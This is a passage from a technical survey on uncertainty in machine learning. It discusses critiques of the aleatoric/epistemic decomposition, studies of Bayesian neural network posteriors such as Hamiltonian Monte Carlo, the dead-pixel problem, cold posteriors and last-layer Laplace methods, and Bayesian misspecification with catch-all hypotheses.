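Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) object to the measures themselves in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. They list properties that a measure of ignorance should have. For example, it should be highest when the learner knows nothing, and it should stay the same when a belief shifts to a different range of values without changing its spread.

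Mutual information has neither property. For the untossed bent coin, where every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. For a coin known to be either two-headed or two-tailed, it gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, the maximum, even though every other kind of coin has been ruled out. Wimmer and colleagues also compare two equally wide ranges for the chance of heads, 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.45 to 0.85, and find that mutual information is higher for the second. They conclude that it measures conflict between the candidates more than ignorance.

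The numbers correctly measure only how much learning the right model would help in predicting the next outcome. Learning the exact bias of a bent coin helps only somewhat, because most bent coins remain hard to predict, while learning whether a coin has two heads or two tails removes all doubt about the next flip.

Wimmer and colleagues also object to adding the two parts together. Before any data arrive, total uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even for a random process. They suggest treating the difference as, at best, a lower limit on the true randomness.

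They also tested the measures on image classifiers, using ensembles of ten networks and a Laplace approximation, which represents the posterior as a bell-shaped distribution around one trained network. Adding training images should not change how random the labels are, but in three of four tests the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, and epistemic uncertainty stayed very low in all but one of the tests.

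In a further test, networks that had learned to tell tall rectangles from wide ones received random polygons. Total uncertainty rose with both the Laplace method and the ensemble, so it served as a warning in either case. The Laplace method attributed almost all of the increase to ignorance, while the ensemble divided it between ignorance and chance.

### Conflicting definitions and overlapping estimates

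Kirchhof and colleagues collect the definitions in use and find that they contradict one another even in very simple cases. The coin that is either two-headed or two-tailed is one such case:

| Definition of epistemic uncertainty | Result for this coin |
|---|---|
| How much the remaining models disagree | Maximal |
| How many models remain plausible | Close to minimal |
| How far the input is from the training data | Depends on which data are nearby |

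The definition based on distance leads to the novelty detectors that a later section covers.

Usage varies even more in work on language models. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) includes instructions for a language model to sort another model's wrong answers into two types. An error is "epistemic" if the reasoning was confident and "aleatoric" if it expressed doubt or mentioned missing information. Under the definitions above, a stated lack of knowledge would be epistemic.

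Conversation makes the boundary harder to draw. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric if the chatbot has to answer at once, because knowing more about films would not reveal which country the user meant. But if the chatbot can ask, it can reduce the uncertainty, which then looks epistemic.

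In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can carry much of the same information. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, which compared many estimation methods, including ensembles. The two estimates ranked inputs in almost the same order, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. They were also about equally good at detecting out-of-distribution images and at predicting where human labelers disagreed.

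This contradicts Kendall and Gal's expectation that aleatoric uncertainty would not rise on unfamiliar inputs. Kirchhof and colleagues' explanation is that networks often spread their probabilities more evenly on such inputs, which raises the average entropy. When this happens, either estimate can serve as a warning, but a high epistemic estimate is weak evidence that the uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than noise.

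### Several quantities under two names

For Bickford Smith and colleagues the underlying trouble is that researchers want to measure more than two things. "Aleatoric uncertainty" may refer to any of these:

- the uncertainty that would remain in the model's predictions after unlimited data
- the average entropy of the candidate models now, which is the term in the formula
- the actual randomness in the data used for training or testing

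For the bent coin, the formula gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.72 bits before the first toss. This can differ from the uncertainty that unlimited tosses would leave, which is 1 bit if the coin is fair and none if it always lands heads. The 0.72 figure is a forecast based on current beliefs, averaged over the coins that might have come out of the box. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested such forecasts in simulations simple enough for exact calculation, in which unlimited data would reveal the truth. Even in these simulations, forecasts based on few observations could be far off.

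The epistemic term is a forecast of how much uncertainty more data would remove. The forecast depends on the model's beliefs and is least reliable when the model has little relevant data, which limits its use as a warning signal. Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone does not show whether a model deserves trust, and that users need to check its predictions against outside evidence.

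### Deriving the measures from one loss

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* offers a reply to the complaint that there are too many competing measures. In it, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) derive the measures from a single quantity. The usual way to score a model is to draw outcomes from reality and see how well the model predicted them. Subjective risk reverses the roles. It draws outcomes from the model's own prediction and scores the true probabilities against them, so it is high when the model expects things that are in fact improbable. Averaged over the candidate models, it divides into three parts:

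average subjective risk = bias + epistemic uncertainty + aleatoric uncertainty.

Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. With cross-entropy loss, the other two terms are exactly the mutual information and the average entropy. With squared error, they are measures based on variance. Alamri and colleagues therefore see many of the rival measures as compatible, because they follow from different losses.

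The derivation also explains why the category of a disagreement depends on how the models will be used. If a developer will deploy one of the models that predict 90/10 and 10/90 without knowing which is better, the disagreement between them is epistemic. If the developer will always average the two, the deployed system predicts 50/50, and the disagreement becomes part of that prediction's entropy.

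This makes the formula coherent but no better at warning of errors, because computing the bias requires the true probabilities. Suppose both models predict 90/10 and the truth is 10/90. The epistemic term is zero, the aleatoric term is 0.47 bits and the bias is 2.54 bits, so most of the total is bias, which can't be computed from the models' predictions alone. Alamri and colleagues discuss two other studies from 2026, by Jimenez and colleagues and by Wizgall and colleagues, that count bias as part of epistemic uncertainty. Both found that existing estimates respond only weakly to bias.

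### Separating the two by design

Another approach is to build a system that gets the two estimates from different sources. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers. Its example is the restaurant review "The waiter was efficient, I suppose." A model may be unsure about this review because few training reviews contained such hedged praise, or because readers would disagree about what it means.

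The system has five prediction components on top of one language model and uses the variance between them as the epistemic estimate. The aleatoric estimate comes from a separate output that learns to predict how much human labelers disagree. The table compares rank correlations for one version of the system and an ordinary ensemble.

| Data set | Epistemic estimate and errors: ensemble | Same: new system | Aleatoric estimate and labeler disagreement: ensemble | Same: new system |
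|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Emotions | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Hate speech | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Most of the improvement is in the aleatoric estimate, as expected for a system trained on examples of human disagreement. No comparable labels exist for ignorance, and the epistemic estimate improved only slightly. Its correlation with errors also does not show how it would behave on unfamiliar text.

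### Choosing the split to suit a decision

Several critics would keep some form of the distinction if its users state its purpose. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision and the loss associated with it. Uncertainty is then the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action, and its reducible part is how much specified new data is expected to lower that loss.

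An even-money bet of one unit on the next toss shows this. Without further information, each coin below has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the average winnings are zero. The table gives the average winnings for someone who first watches some test tosses.

| Coin | Mutual information (bits) | After one test toss | After unlimited test tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bent, all biases equally likely | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
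| Either two-headed or two-tailed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Test tosses are useless for the fair coin and very useful for the coin with two identical sides. Mutual information ranks the three coins in the same order, even though it doesn't meet Wimmer and colleagues' standards for a measure of ignorance. That ranking may help explain why mutual information works well in active learning, where a system chooses which examples people should label next. Bickford Smith and colleagues report that it works better than total entropy for choosing those examples.

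Whether an uncertainty is labelled as chance or ignorance matters less when the label would not change any decision. A risk-analysis report from PNNL, a US national laboratory, mentions the view that ambiguity about the categories is unimportant in such cases. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the terms remain useful, especially for choosing training data, but ask researchers to state which definition they are using and for what purpose.

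The statement of purpose has to include which data the system can obtain. In Young's example, a system that responds to high epistemic uncertainty about the blue coin by collecting more of its usual data will toss the red coin again and learn nothing about the blue one.

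## Whether Bayesian neural networks know what they do not know

The candidate models in the entropy formula ideally come from a posterior distribution. A Bayesian neural network has a posterior over its weights instead of a single fitted value for each, and it averages the predictions of many weight settings. If these predictions are similar on familiar inputs but differ on unfamiliar ones, the average is less confident on the unfamiliar inputs.

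### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The calculation starts from a prior, p(w), which is a probability distribution over possible weight settings w before any data arrive. Researchers usually choose a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centered on zero for every weight. The likelihood, p(data | w), is the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct training labels. Bayes' rule combines the two:

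p(w | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) ÷ p(data).

The divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a new input x, the network's prediction is the average of p(y | x, w) over the posterior.

Suppose there are only three possible settings, equally probable at first, and they assign the training labels probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.0001. The last three columns show the posterior and the predictions for two new photographs.

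| Setting | Likelihood | Posterior | "Cat", familiar photograph | "Cat", unfamiliar photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 49.9% | 95% | 95% |
| B | 0.02 | 49.9% | 95% | 5% |
| C | 0.0001 | 0.2% | 20% | 50% |
| Average | | | 95% | 50% |

Ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights. If training penalizes large weights, it searches for the setting with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Here that would be A or B, and either one assigns 95% probability to its answer for each photograph. The average is uncertain about the second photograph only because A and B happen to give different answers for it.

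### Distance from the data

A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts a prior directly on functions, can guarantee such disagreement. Its kernel is a formula for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. One common kernel sets the correlation to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the inputs in suitable units. If the prior variance is 1 and the model has one exact observation, the remaining variance at distance d is 1 − e^(−d²). This is 0 at the observed point, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2, so the uncertainty is almost back to its prior level by distance 2.

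The guarantee depends on the kernel. A periodic kernel treats inputs one full period apart as identical, so the same observation would leave no uncertainty at an input one period away, however long the period is.

Bayes' rule does not involve distance, and a prior over network weights need not make predictions more uncertain as inputs get further from the data. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2021) shows that replacing a network with its linear approximation around the fitted weights gives a model equivalent to a Gaussian process. The kernel of that process depends on how the network's output responds to small changes in its weights. Two inputs that look nothing alike can count as similar under this kernel if the same weight changes affect both outputs in the same way.

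### Four ways to approximate the posterior

A network may have millions of weights, so nobody can compute the average exactly.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts it to match the posterior as closely as possible. This turns the problem into ordinary optimization, but independent curves can't represent dependencies between weights.

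Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the method keeps dropout active at prediction time and uses the variation between runs as a measure of uncertainty.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior, centered on the MAP solution. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the posterior falls away more sharply. The true posterior may be lopsided, in which case the symmetric Gaussian includes weights that fit the data badly. Immer and colleagues show that predictions improve greatly when made with a linear approximation of the network, because the usual way of computing the Gaussian already assumes that approximation.

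Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape where lower ground represents more probable weights. In each round, the algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it for many small steps, then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for simulation errors. If the algorithm could run forever, its samples would follow the true posterior.

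### The Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study

Poor results from the methods that need less computation could be due to the approximation or to the posterior itself. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, tried to separate the two by running HMC on a realistic network, however much computation it took. They used a 20-layer ResNet, 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10 and 512 of Google's TPU chips. Each sample took about an hour and 70,248 steps, all computed on the full data set. Three independent runs produced 720 usable samples. The total computation was equivalent to more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training, compared with 500 for the plain network.

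The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and average accuracy on corrupted ones. Langevin sampling is related to HMC but requires less computation, using small batches of data and omitting the accept-or-reject step.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 78.8% |
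| HMC | 89.6% | 70.9% |

HMC had the highest accuracy on familiar images and the lowest on corrupted ones, where it did no better than a single plain network. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suggest that other Bayesian methods' success on corrupted images may be a sign that they approximate the posterior poorly. Results from Langevin sampling fit that suggestion, since a refined version agreed with HMC's answers on corrupted images slightly more often than the unrefined one (80% against 78%) but had an accuracy of only 73.4%.

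A loss of accuracy would matter less if confidence fell with it, but the calibration results under corruption were mixed, with no consistent advantage for HMC. HMC's confidence was somewhat better than an ensemble's at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers (AUROC 0.88 against 0.85). The two were almost equal at separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of objects from other classes (0.857 and 0.853). On a simple curve-fitting problem with one input, uncertainty grew with distance from the data, as the theory had led people to hope.

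Nobody can prove that a sampler has found every important region of the posterior. The three runs passed a standard convergence check for about 91% of the predicted probabilities, but some weights clearly differed between runs. The study also didn't use data augmentation, the usual practice of adding flipped and shifted copies of images, so all the accuracies are lower than such networks normally reach.

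### The dead pixel

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains much of the loss. Its simplest example uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels near the edge are black in every image. Black pixels have the value zero, so the first-layer weights attached to them are always multiplied by zero and don't affect how well the network fits the training data. The posterior for each of these weights is therefore identical to its prior.

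MAP training instead pushes these weights to zero, because the prior is highest there and the data do not constrain them. If the pixel is nonzero in a later input, it does not affect the fitted network's output, while every posterior sample multiplies it by a random weight.

Suppose that 100 edge pixels were always black in training and that each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments. If all 100 pixels now have a brightness of 1 and the rest of the image contributes a total of zero to a ReLU unit's input, that input has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1.

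| | Edge black | Edge at brightness 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the unit, fitted network | 0 | 0 |
| Input to the unit, posterior samples | 0 in every sample | Typically between −1 and 1 |
| Average output of the unit, fitted network | 0 | 0 |
| Average output of the unit, posterior samples | 0 | 0.40 |

A ReLU passes on only positive inputs, so averaging does not cancel the noise. With random pixel noise of standard deviation 3, which the researchers also tested, the unit's average output would be about 1.2. The same thing happens in every first-layer unit, each with its own random weights. In a model that is linear in its weights, the positive and negative errors would cancel, and the average prediction would match the fitted model's.

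Dead pixels are one case of a general rule. If some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data, the posterior keeps the full prior spread in the corresponding direction. For example, if two neighboring pixels always have the same brightness, their difference is always zero. Convolutional networks have a similar weakness for patterns that hold in every small patch of an image.

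Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues checked the prediction by adding noise to MNIST images along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The Bayesian average lost accuracy, while the MAP network's accuracy barely changed. Random noise and other corruptions that break such regularities also did more harm than rotating or shifting the digits. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the earlier study's ResNet was 44% accurate with HMC and 69% accurate with MAP training. On brightened or foggy MNIST digits, one Bayesian network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

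Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution, and dropout avoids it because it is also close to MAP training. Both need a penalty on large weights, because ordinary training without one would leave the edge weights at their random starting values.

The posterior in this example is calculated correctly from a poor prior, which treats a speck at the edge as just as likely to matter as a stroke in the middle. The training data contain no information about the edge weights, so uncertainty about them is justified. The fitted network's zero weights amount to the opposite assumption, that anything new at the edge is irrelevant. That works for noise, but if a mark at the edge changed the correct label, the network's prediction and confidence would stay the same.

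Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues object to using a Bayesian network only to flag unusual inputs while another model does the labelling. They argue that many of the corrupted images are still easy to recognize, and that a good measure of uncertainty should not be close to total ignorance after a small change. Their tests also give little support to this use. Under strong corruption, the Bayesian network's calibration was much worse than an ensemble's, and for two kinds of corruption it was worse than a single network's.

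They also propose a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training images hardly vary. This prior improved accuracy under most corruptions and made the Bayesian network competitive with ensembles. But it didn't help when the training images contained a group of pixels that revealed the label and was absent in testing. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights.

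### Cold posteriors

A year before the HMC study, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, had reported that the posterior gave poor predictions even on familiar data. They found that predictions improved after they sharpened the posterior with a temperature T below 1:

p_T(w | data) ∝ p(w | data)^(1/T).

If two settings have posterior probabilities of 60% and 40%, a temperature of 0.1 raises their ratio from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the probabilities become 98% and 2%. This temperature affects the likelihood in the same way as counting every training example ten times. At a temperature of zero, only the MAP solutions remain.

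Wenzel and colleagues tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a text classifier on film reviews. At temperature T = 1, which gives the true posterior, both did worse than the same networks with ordinary training. The image classifier improved at temperatures below 0.1 and stayed better even at 0.0001. Lowering the temperature exaggerates the evidence. If that improves predictions, the prior, the likelihood or the sampling must be wrong, and a more accurate approximation of the same posterior may not help.

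Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation. When they reran the image experiment with the earlier team's code, lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.1% with augmentation but reduced it from 86.9% to 85.2% without it. This may be because the usual likelihood doesn't count the extra evidence from altered copies of an image, and a lower temperature partly makes up for the omission.

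Later work found other causes. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the cold posterior effect with each of the three factors in its title separately. Curation here means selecting examples with clear labels. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation can account for only part of the effect. A 2023 review, *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, still described the effect as not fully explained.

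According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a wrong prior or likelihood produces the cold posterior effect only when the resulting posterior underfits, or fits the data too loosely. The paper also shows that a cold posterior is equivalent to an ordinary posterior with a different prior and likelihood, so using one need not violate Bayesian principles. The effect also appears outside classification. In *Priors Matter* (2025), a Bayesian system that learns to play simple video games performed better at lower temperatures.

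Cooling shrinks the random weights behind the dead-pixel problem, but it helps only in some cases. On a small MNIST network with noisy images, a temperature of 0.001 removed HMC's disadvantage. Across a wider range of corruptions, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt with other changes and made little difference on average. Cooling also reduces the disagreement meant to serve as the warning.

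### A Bayesian last layer

The theorem of Hein and colleagues showed that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% far from the data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that uncertainty about the weights of the last layer alone can stop this in classifiers with two classes. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn the input into a list of features φ. The last layer has average weights μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes their spread. A standard approximation gives the averaged prediction a gap between the two classes of

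z = μ·φ ÷ √(1 + (π/8) × φᵀΣφ).

The numerator is the gap in the plain network. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the distance, and so does the numerator. The variance of the gap, φᵀΣφ, grows with the square of the distance, but the denominator takes a square root, so it also grows in proportion to the distance and the ratio levels off. The limit of |z| is at most ‖μ‖ ÷ √((π/8) × λ), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector μ and λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction.

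The effect appears in the two-class example used earlier for the ReLU theorem, where the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. Suppose the only feature is the distance, and its weight has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Distance | Plain network | Bayesian last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 70.0% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 82.1% |
| 20 | 99.995% | 82.9% |
| Limit | 100% | 83.1% |

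A bound below 100% can still be high. If the training data had determined the weight more precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound would be 99.97%.

Kristiadi and colleagues applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. They tested it on noise images multiplied by 100, which puts the pixel values far outside the range of real images. Average confidence on this noise was 98.9% without the approximation and 50.6% with it. Average confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%. The approximation does not move the boundary between the two classes, so it does not affect accuracy.

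The theorem does not apply to more than two classes. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the Bayesian last layer lowered confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a network trained on ten CIFAR-10 classes, but confidence stayed at 99.9% for one trained on ten MNIST classes. A Laplace approximation covering all the layers lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6%, but predictions on the test set took 21.5 seconds instead of 0.9.

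The gains were smaller on real images, where the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 0.958 to 0.964. Kristiadi and colleagues had chosen the prior's variance partly to make confidence low on noise images, so the tests on scaled noise were not entirely independent of the tuning.

Ovadia and colleagues found that making only the last layer Bayesian, through variational inference or dropout, produced more confident errors on unrelated text than the plain network did. If the fixed layers give a dog the same features as a truck, no distribution over the last layer's weights can separate them.

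### The defenders' case and larger models

Defenders of Bayesian deep learning argue that many of its apparent failures come from crude approximations. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that deep ensembles, often described as a non-Bayesian rival, approximate the Bayesian average better than some standard Bayesian methods do. The HMC study by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues draws on this argument and supports it for ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the ensemble chose the same class as HMC 91.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for variational inference. Wilson and Izmailov also defended simple Gaussian priors, arguing that they favor useful functions when combined with a suitable network design. The HMC results on familiar data fit that view, but the dead-pixel result shows that such a prior can be harmful when the data shift.

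Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, argue that cost is no longer a good objection. Once training has found a good starting point, they write, sampling takes about as long as the training did, whereas it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. They collect results from several studies:

- For an image classifier with 73 million weights, sampling lowered calibration error from 0.014 to 0.005 compared with averaging weights along the training path.
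- For a version of the language model Llama 3 in which 218 million of the 8 billion weights were sampled, the AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution text rose from 0.80 to 0.95. The loss on English text got slightly worse, from 4.20 to 4.40.

These samplers leave out HMC's accept-or-reject step. Sommer and Rügamer argue that this error is smaller than the errors from poor starting points and too few samples. They acknowledge that current uses mostly involve millions of weights, and that exploring the posterior widely and storing the samples remain unsolved. The image-classifier results they collect are for standard test sets, so they don't show whether the new samplers would avoid HMC's losses on corrupted images.

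Work on language models usually makes only a small part of the model Bayesian. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over the small matrices that LoRA adds to a large model and trains to adapt it. The tests used questions from subjects increasingly unlike those in the training questions. On the most distant subjects, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest calibration error in computer science, law and health, but a Laplace approximation added after training did better in engineering. The Laplace approximation was also better calibrated on familiar questions and under small shifts.

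*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (2025) studies models that send each piece of text through only a few of their many component networks, or experts. It applies a Laplace approximation to one layer in each active expert. The method improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data in two such models, the larger with 16 billion weights. It also outperformed ensembles while storing only one model.

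These gains in calibration are useful, but the posterior covers only uncertainty about the selected weights. In an adapted model, for example, the method treats the remaining pretrained weights as known, so gaps in what the model learned during pretraining may not appear as disagreement between posterior samples.

### What a usable posterior would require

A posterior would have to meet several requirements before its disagreement could serve as a general warning of incompetence.

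| Requirement | Current position |
|---|---|
| Affordable computation | Met for last layers and small added components, and increasingly for medium-sized networks, but not for all the weights of a large language model |
| No loss of accuracy on familiar inputs | Often met, although confidence may become too low |
| Uncertainty that rises with errors under shift | Met in some tests, but HMC gave no consistent advantage in calibration under corruption |
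| A prior that reflects which unfamiliar changes matter | Not met in general, and the proposed replacement fixes only some cases |
| A way to check the uncertainty in a new situation | Not met without labelled examples from that situation |

Faster sampling helps with the first requirement but not the fourth. The training data cannot determine whether a newly lit pixel is noise or a meaningful mark, so the answer has to come from the prior or from new data. Even a perfect calculation divides probability only among the functions the network can represent, and all of them may be wrong.

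## Possibilities the predictor does not represent

The posterior over a network's weights, like every probability distribution over a fixed list of hypotheses, must add up to 100%. Evidence against one hypothesis therefore raises the combined probability of the others, even when all of them are false. Statisticians call a model misspecified if its list leaves out the process that produced the data. Philosophers of science and economists study the closely related problem of theories and outcomes nobody has thought of yet.

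### Near-certainty in a false hypothesis

Suppose a statistician allows only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 30% of the time or that it lands heads 60% of the time, and gives each a prior probability of 50%. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis by 2 (0.6 ÷ 0.3), and each tail multiplies them by 4/7 (0.4 ÷ 0.7). A head and a tail multiply the odds by 8/7, so the odds keep growing as long as heads and tails are equally common.

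| Throws | Heads | Posterior, 30% hypothesis | Posterior, 60% hypothesis | Chance of so few heads if the 60% hypothesis is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 20.8% | 79.2% | 24% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 2.7% |
| 300 | 150 | 0.0000002% | 99.9999998% | 0.03% |

Real throws rarely split exactly in half. In about 4% of runs of 300 throws, a fair coin gives so few heads that the 30% hypothesis leads instead. Whichever hypothesis leads, its posterior is usually close to 100%.

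The 60% hypothesis tends to win because it is closer to the truth. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount, per observation, by which the logarithm of the true probability exceeds the logarithm of the probability under the hypothesis. For the fair coin it is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% hypothesis. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where the posterior ends up when the model is wrong. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the result in this form:

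posterior of θ after n observations ≈ prior of θ × e^(−n × (d(θ) − d*)).

Here d(θ) is the divergence of hypothesis θ, and d* is the smallest divergence on the list. For the 30% hypothesis, d(θ) − d* is 0.067, so after 300 throws the exponential factor is about two in a billion, as in the table. Because the formula contains only differences between divergences, the size of d*, which measures how wrong the best hypothesis is, does not affect how the posterior divides its probability. The posterior therefore cannot show that every hypothesis on the list is false.

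Adding more hypotheses does not remove the problem. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters. Gelman and Shalizi also warn that the closest hypothesis need not give accurate values for the quantities a scientist cares about, or even the best predictions.

Berk showed that several hypotheses can remain plausible and that the posterior need not converge. Suppose the only two hypotheses about the fair coin are that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time, which are equally far from the truth. The odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis are then 1.5 raised to the power of heads minus tails. An excess of 18 heads, which is unremarkable after 300 throws, gives odds of about 1,500 to 1. Later throws will eventually reverse those odds, and the posterior will keep swinging from near-certainty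 in one false hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

### Adding "something else" to the list

One remedy, proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage, is to reserve some probability for hypotheses that nobody has listed. The blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces the discussion, first published in 1962, in which he suggested it. Savage would complete any list with "something else", whose probability is usually vague but very small. George Barnard, another statistician, replied that nobody knows the probability of a penny landing heads given "something else", and Bayes' rule requires that number.

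The posterior for "something else" depends heavily on what that hypothesis predicts. Suppose the statistician gives it a prior of 1% and divides the rest equally between the 30% and 60% hypotheses. After 150 heads in 300 throws, its posterior is 90% if it means that the coin is fair, 40% if every bias is equally likely, and almost zero if the coin lands heads 90% of the time. Each version is also just another named hypothesis, and the truth may lie outside it too.

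The philosopher Abner Shimony named this addition the catch-all hypothesis. It includes every theory that scientists have not yet invented, so Salmon argues in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes* that estimating how well it predicts the evidence would require guessing the future history of science. He proposes comparing only named theories, because the catch-all cancels out of the ratio between two posteriors. In the coin example, this ratio favors the 60% hypothesis over the 30% hypothesis by 500 million to 1. The comparison is correct, but it is no reason to believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

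Dennis Lindley, a Bayesian who took part in the 1962 discussion, answered that all probabilities are conditional on the hypotheses suggested so far, and that a Bayesian can add a new one whenever it appears. Barnard objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of hypotheses are not comparable. If a statistician considers different alternatives for two pennies and gives each a one-in-three chance of being fair, those equal probabilities may not justify the same action for both.

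Ignoring the catch-all can be unsafe even when its prior is tiny. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*, give an example with 26 theories about an urn of 10¹⁵ balls. Under each of theories A to Y, every ball but one has that theory's letter on it, and the remaining ball has a Z. Under theory Z, all the balls have a Z. Theory A has a prior of about 50%, and theory Z has a prior of about 1.5 in 100 million.

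If someone then draws a Z ball, the probability of theory A falls from 50% to less than one in a million. But a person who left out the least likely theories would still put theory A at 50%, because the remaining theories all make a Z ball equally improbable. Fitelson and Thomason conclude that a Bayesian can ignore unknown theories only when certain that none of them explains the observation, or when at least one known theory gives the observation a reasonably high probability.

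### How often scientists have missed the right theory

The history of science gives some idea of how large the reserve should be. According to Votsis's review of *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford's central claim is that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the available evidence supported about as well as the theories they accepted. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives and expects it to affect present science too.

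The argument is aimed at reasoning by elimination, in which scientists accept a theory after ruling out its rivals. This works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, traces the worry to the physicist Pierre Duhem, who asked whether anyone could claim that no other hypothesis is imaginable. Duhem's example was light, which need not consist of either particles or waves.

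Stanford's argument supports keeping a reserve but does not establish how large it should be or which current theories have missing rivals. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* objects that nobody has precisely defined which unconceived alternatives count as relevant, so it is unclear how to count past failures. Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* applies similar reasoning to unconceived observations, instruments and experiments, so scientists may also lack the test that would reveal a missing theory.

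### Bringing in a new hypothesis

When someone thinks of a new theory, they have to assign it a probability. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) describes a proposal, discussed by the philosopher John Earman in 1992, to take the new theory's probability out of the catch-all's share and leave the other theories' probabilities unchanged. Earman was not satisfied with it, because later theories get smaller and smaller probabilities. If the catch-all starts with 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth theory starts with 0.01%.

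Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by giving the catch-all no definite prior or likelihood. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She expects 1% of the dishes from a careful kitchen to be infected and 20% from a careless one. All five tests are positive. With equal priors, carelessness is now more than three million times as probable as care, but even a careless kitchen would have had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing five positives.

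The inspector then thinks of a third explanation, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive result. If she gives it the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even with a prior a thousand times smaller, it would be about three times as probable.

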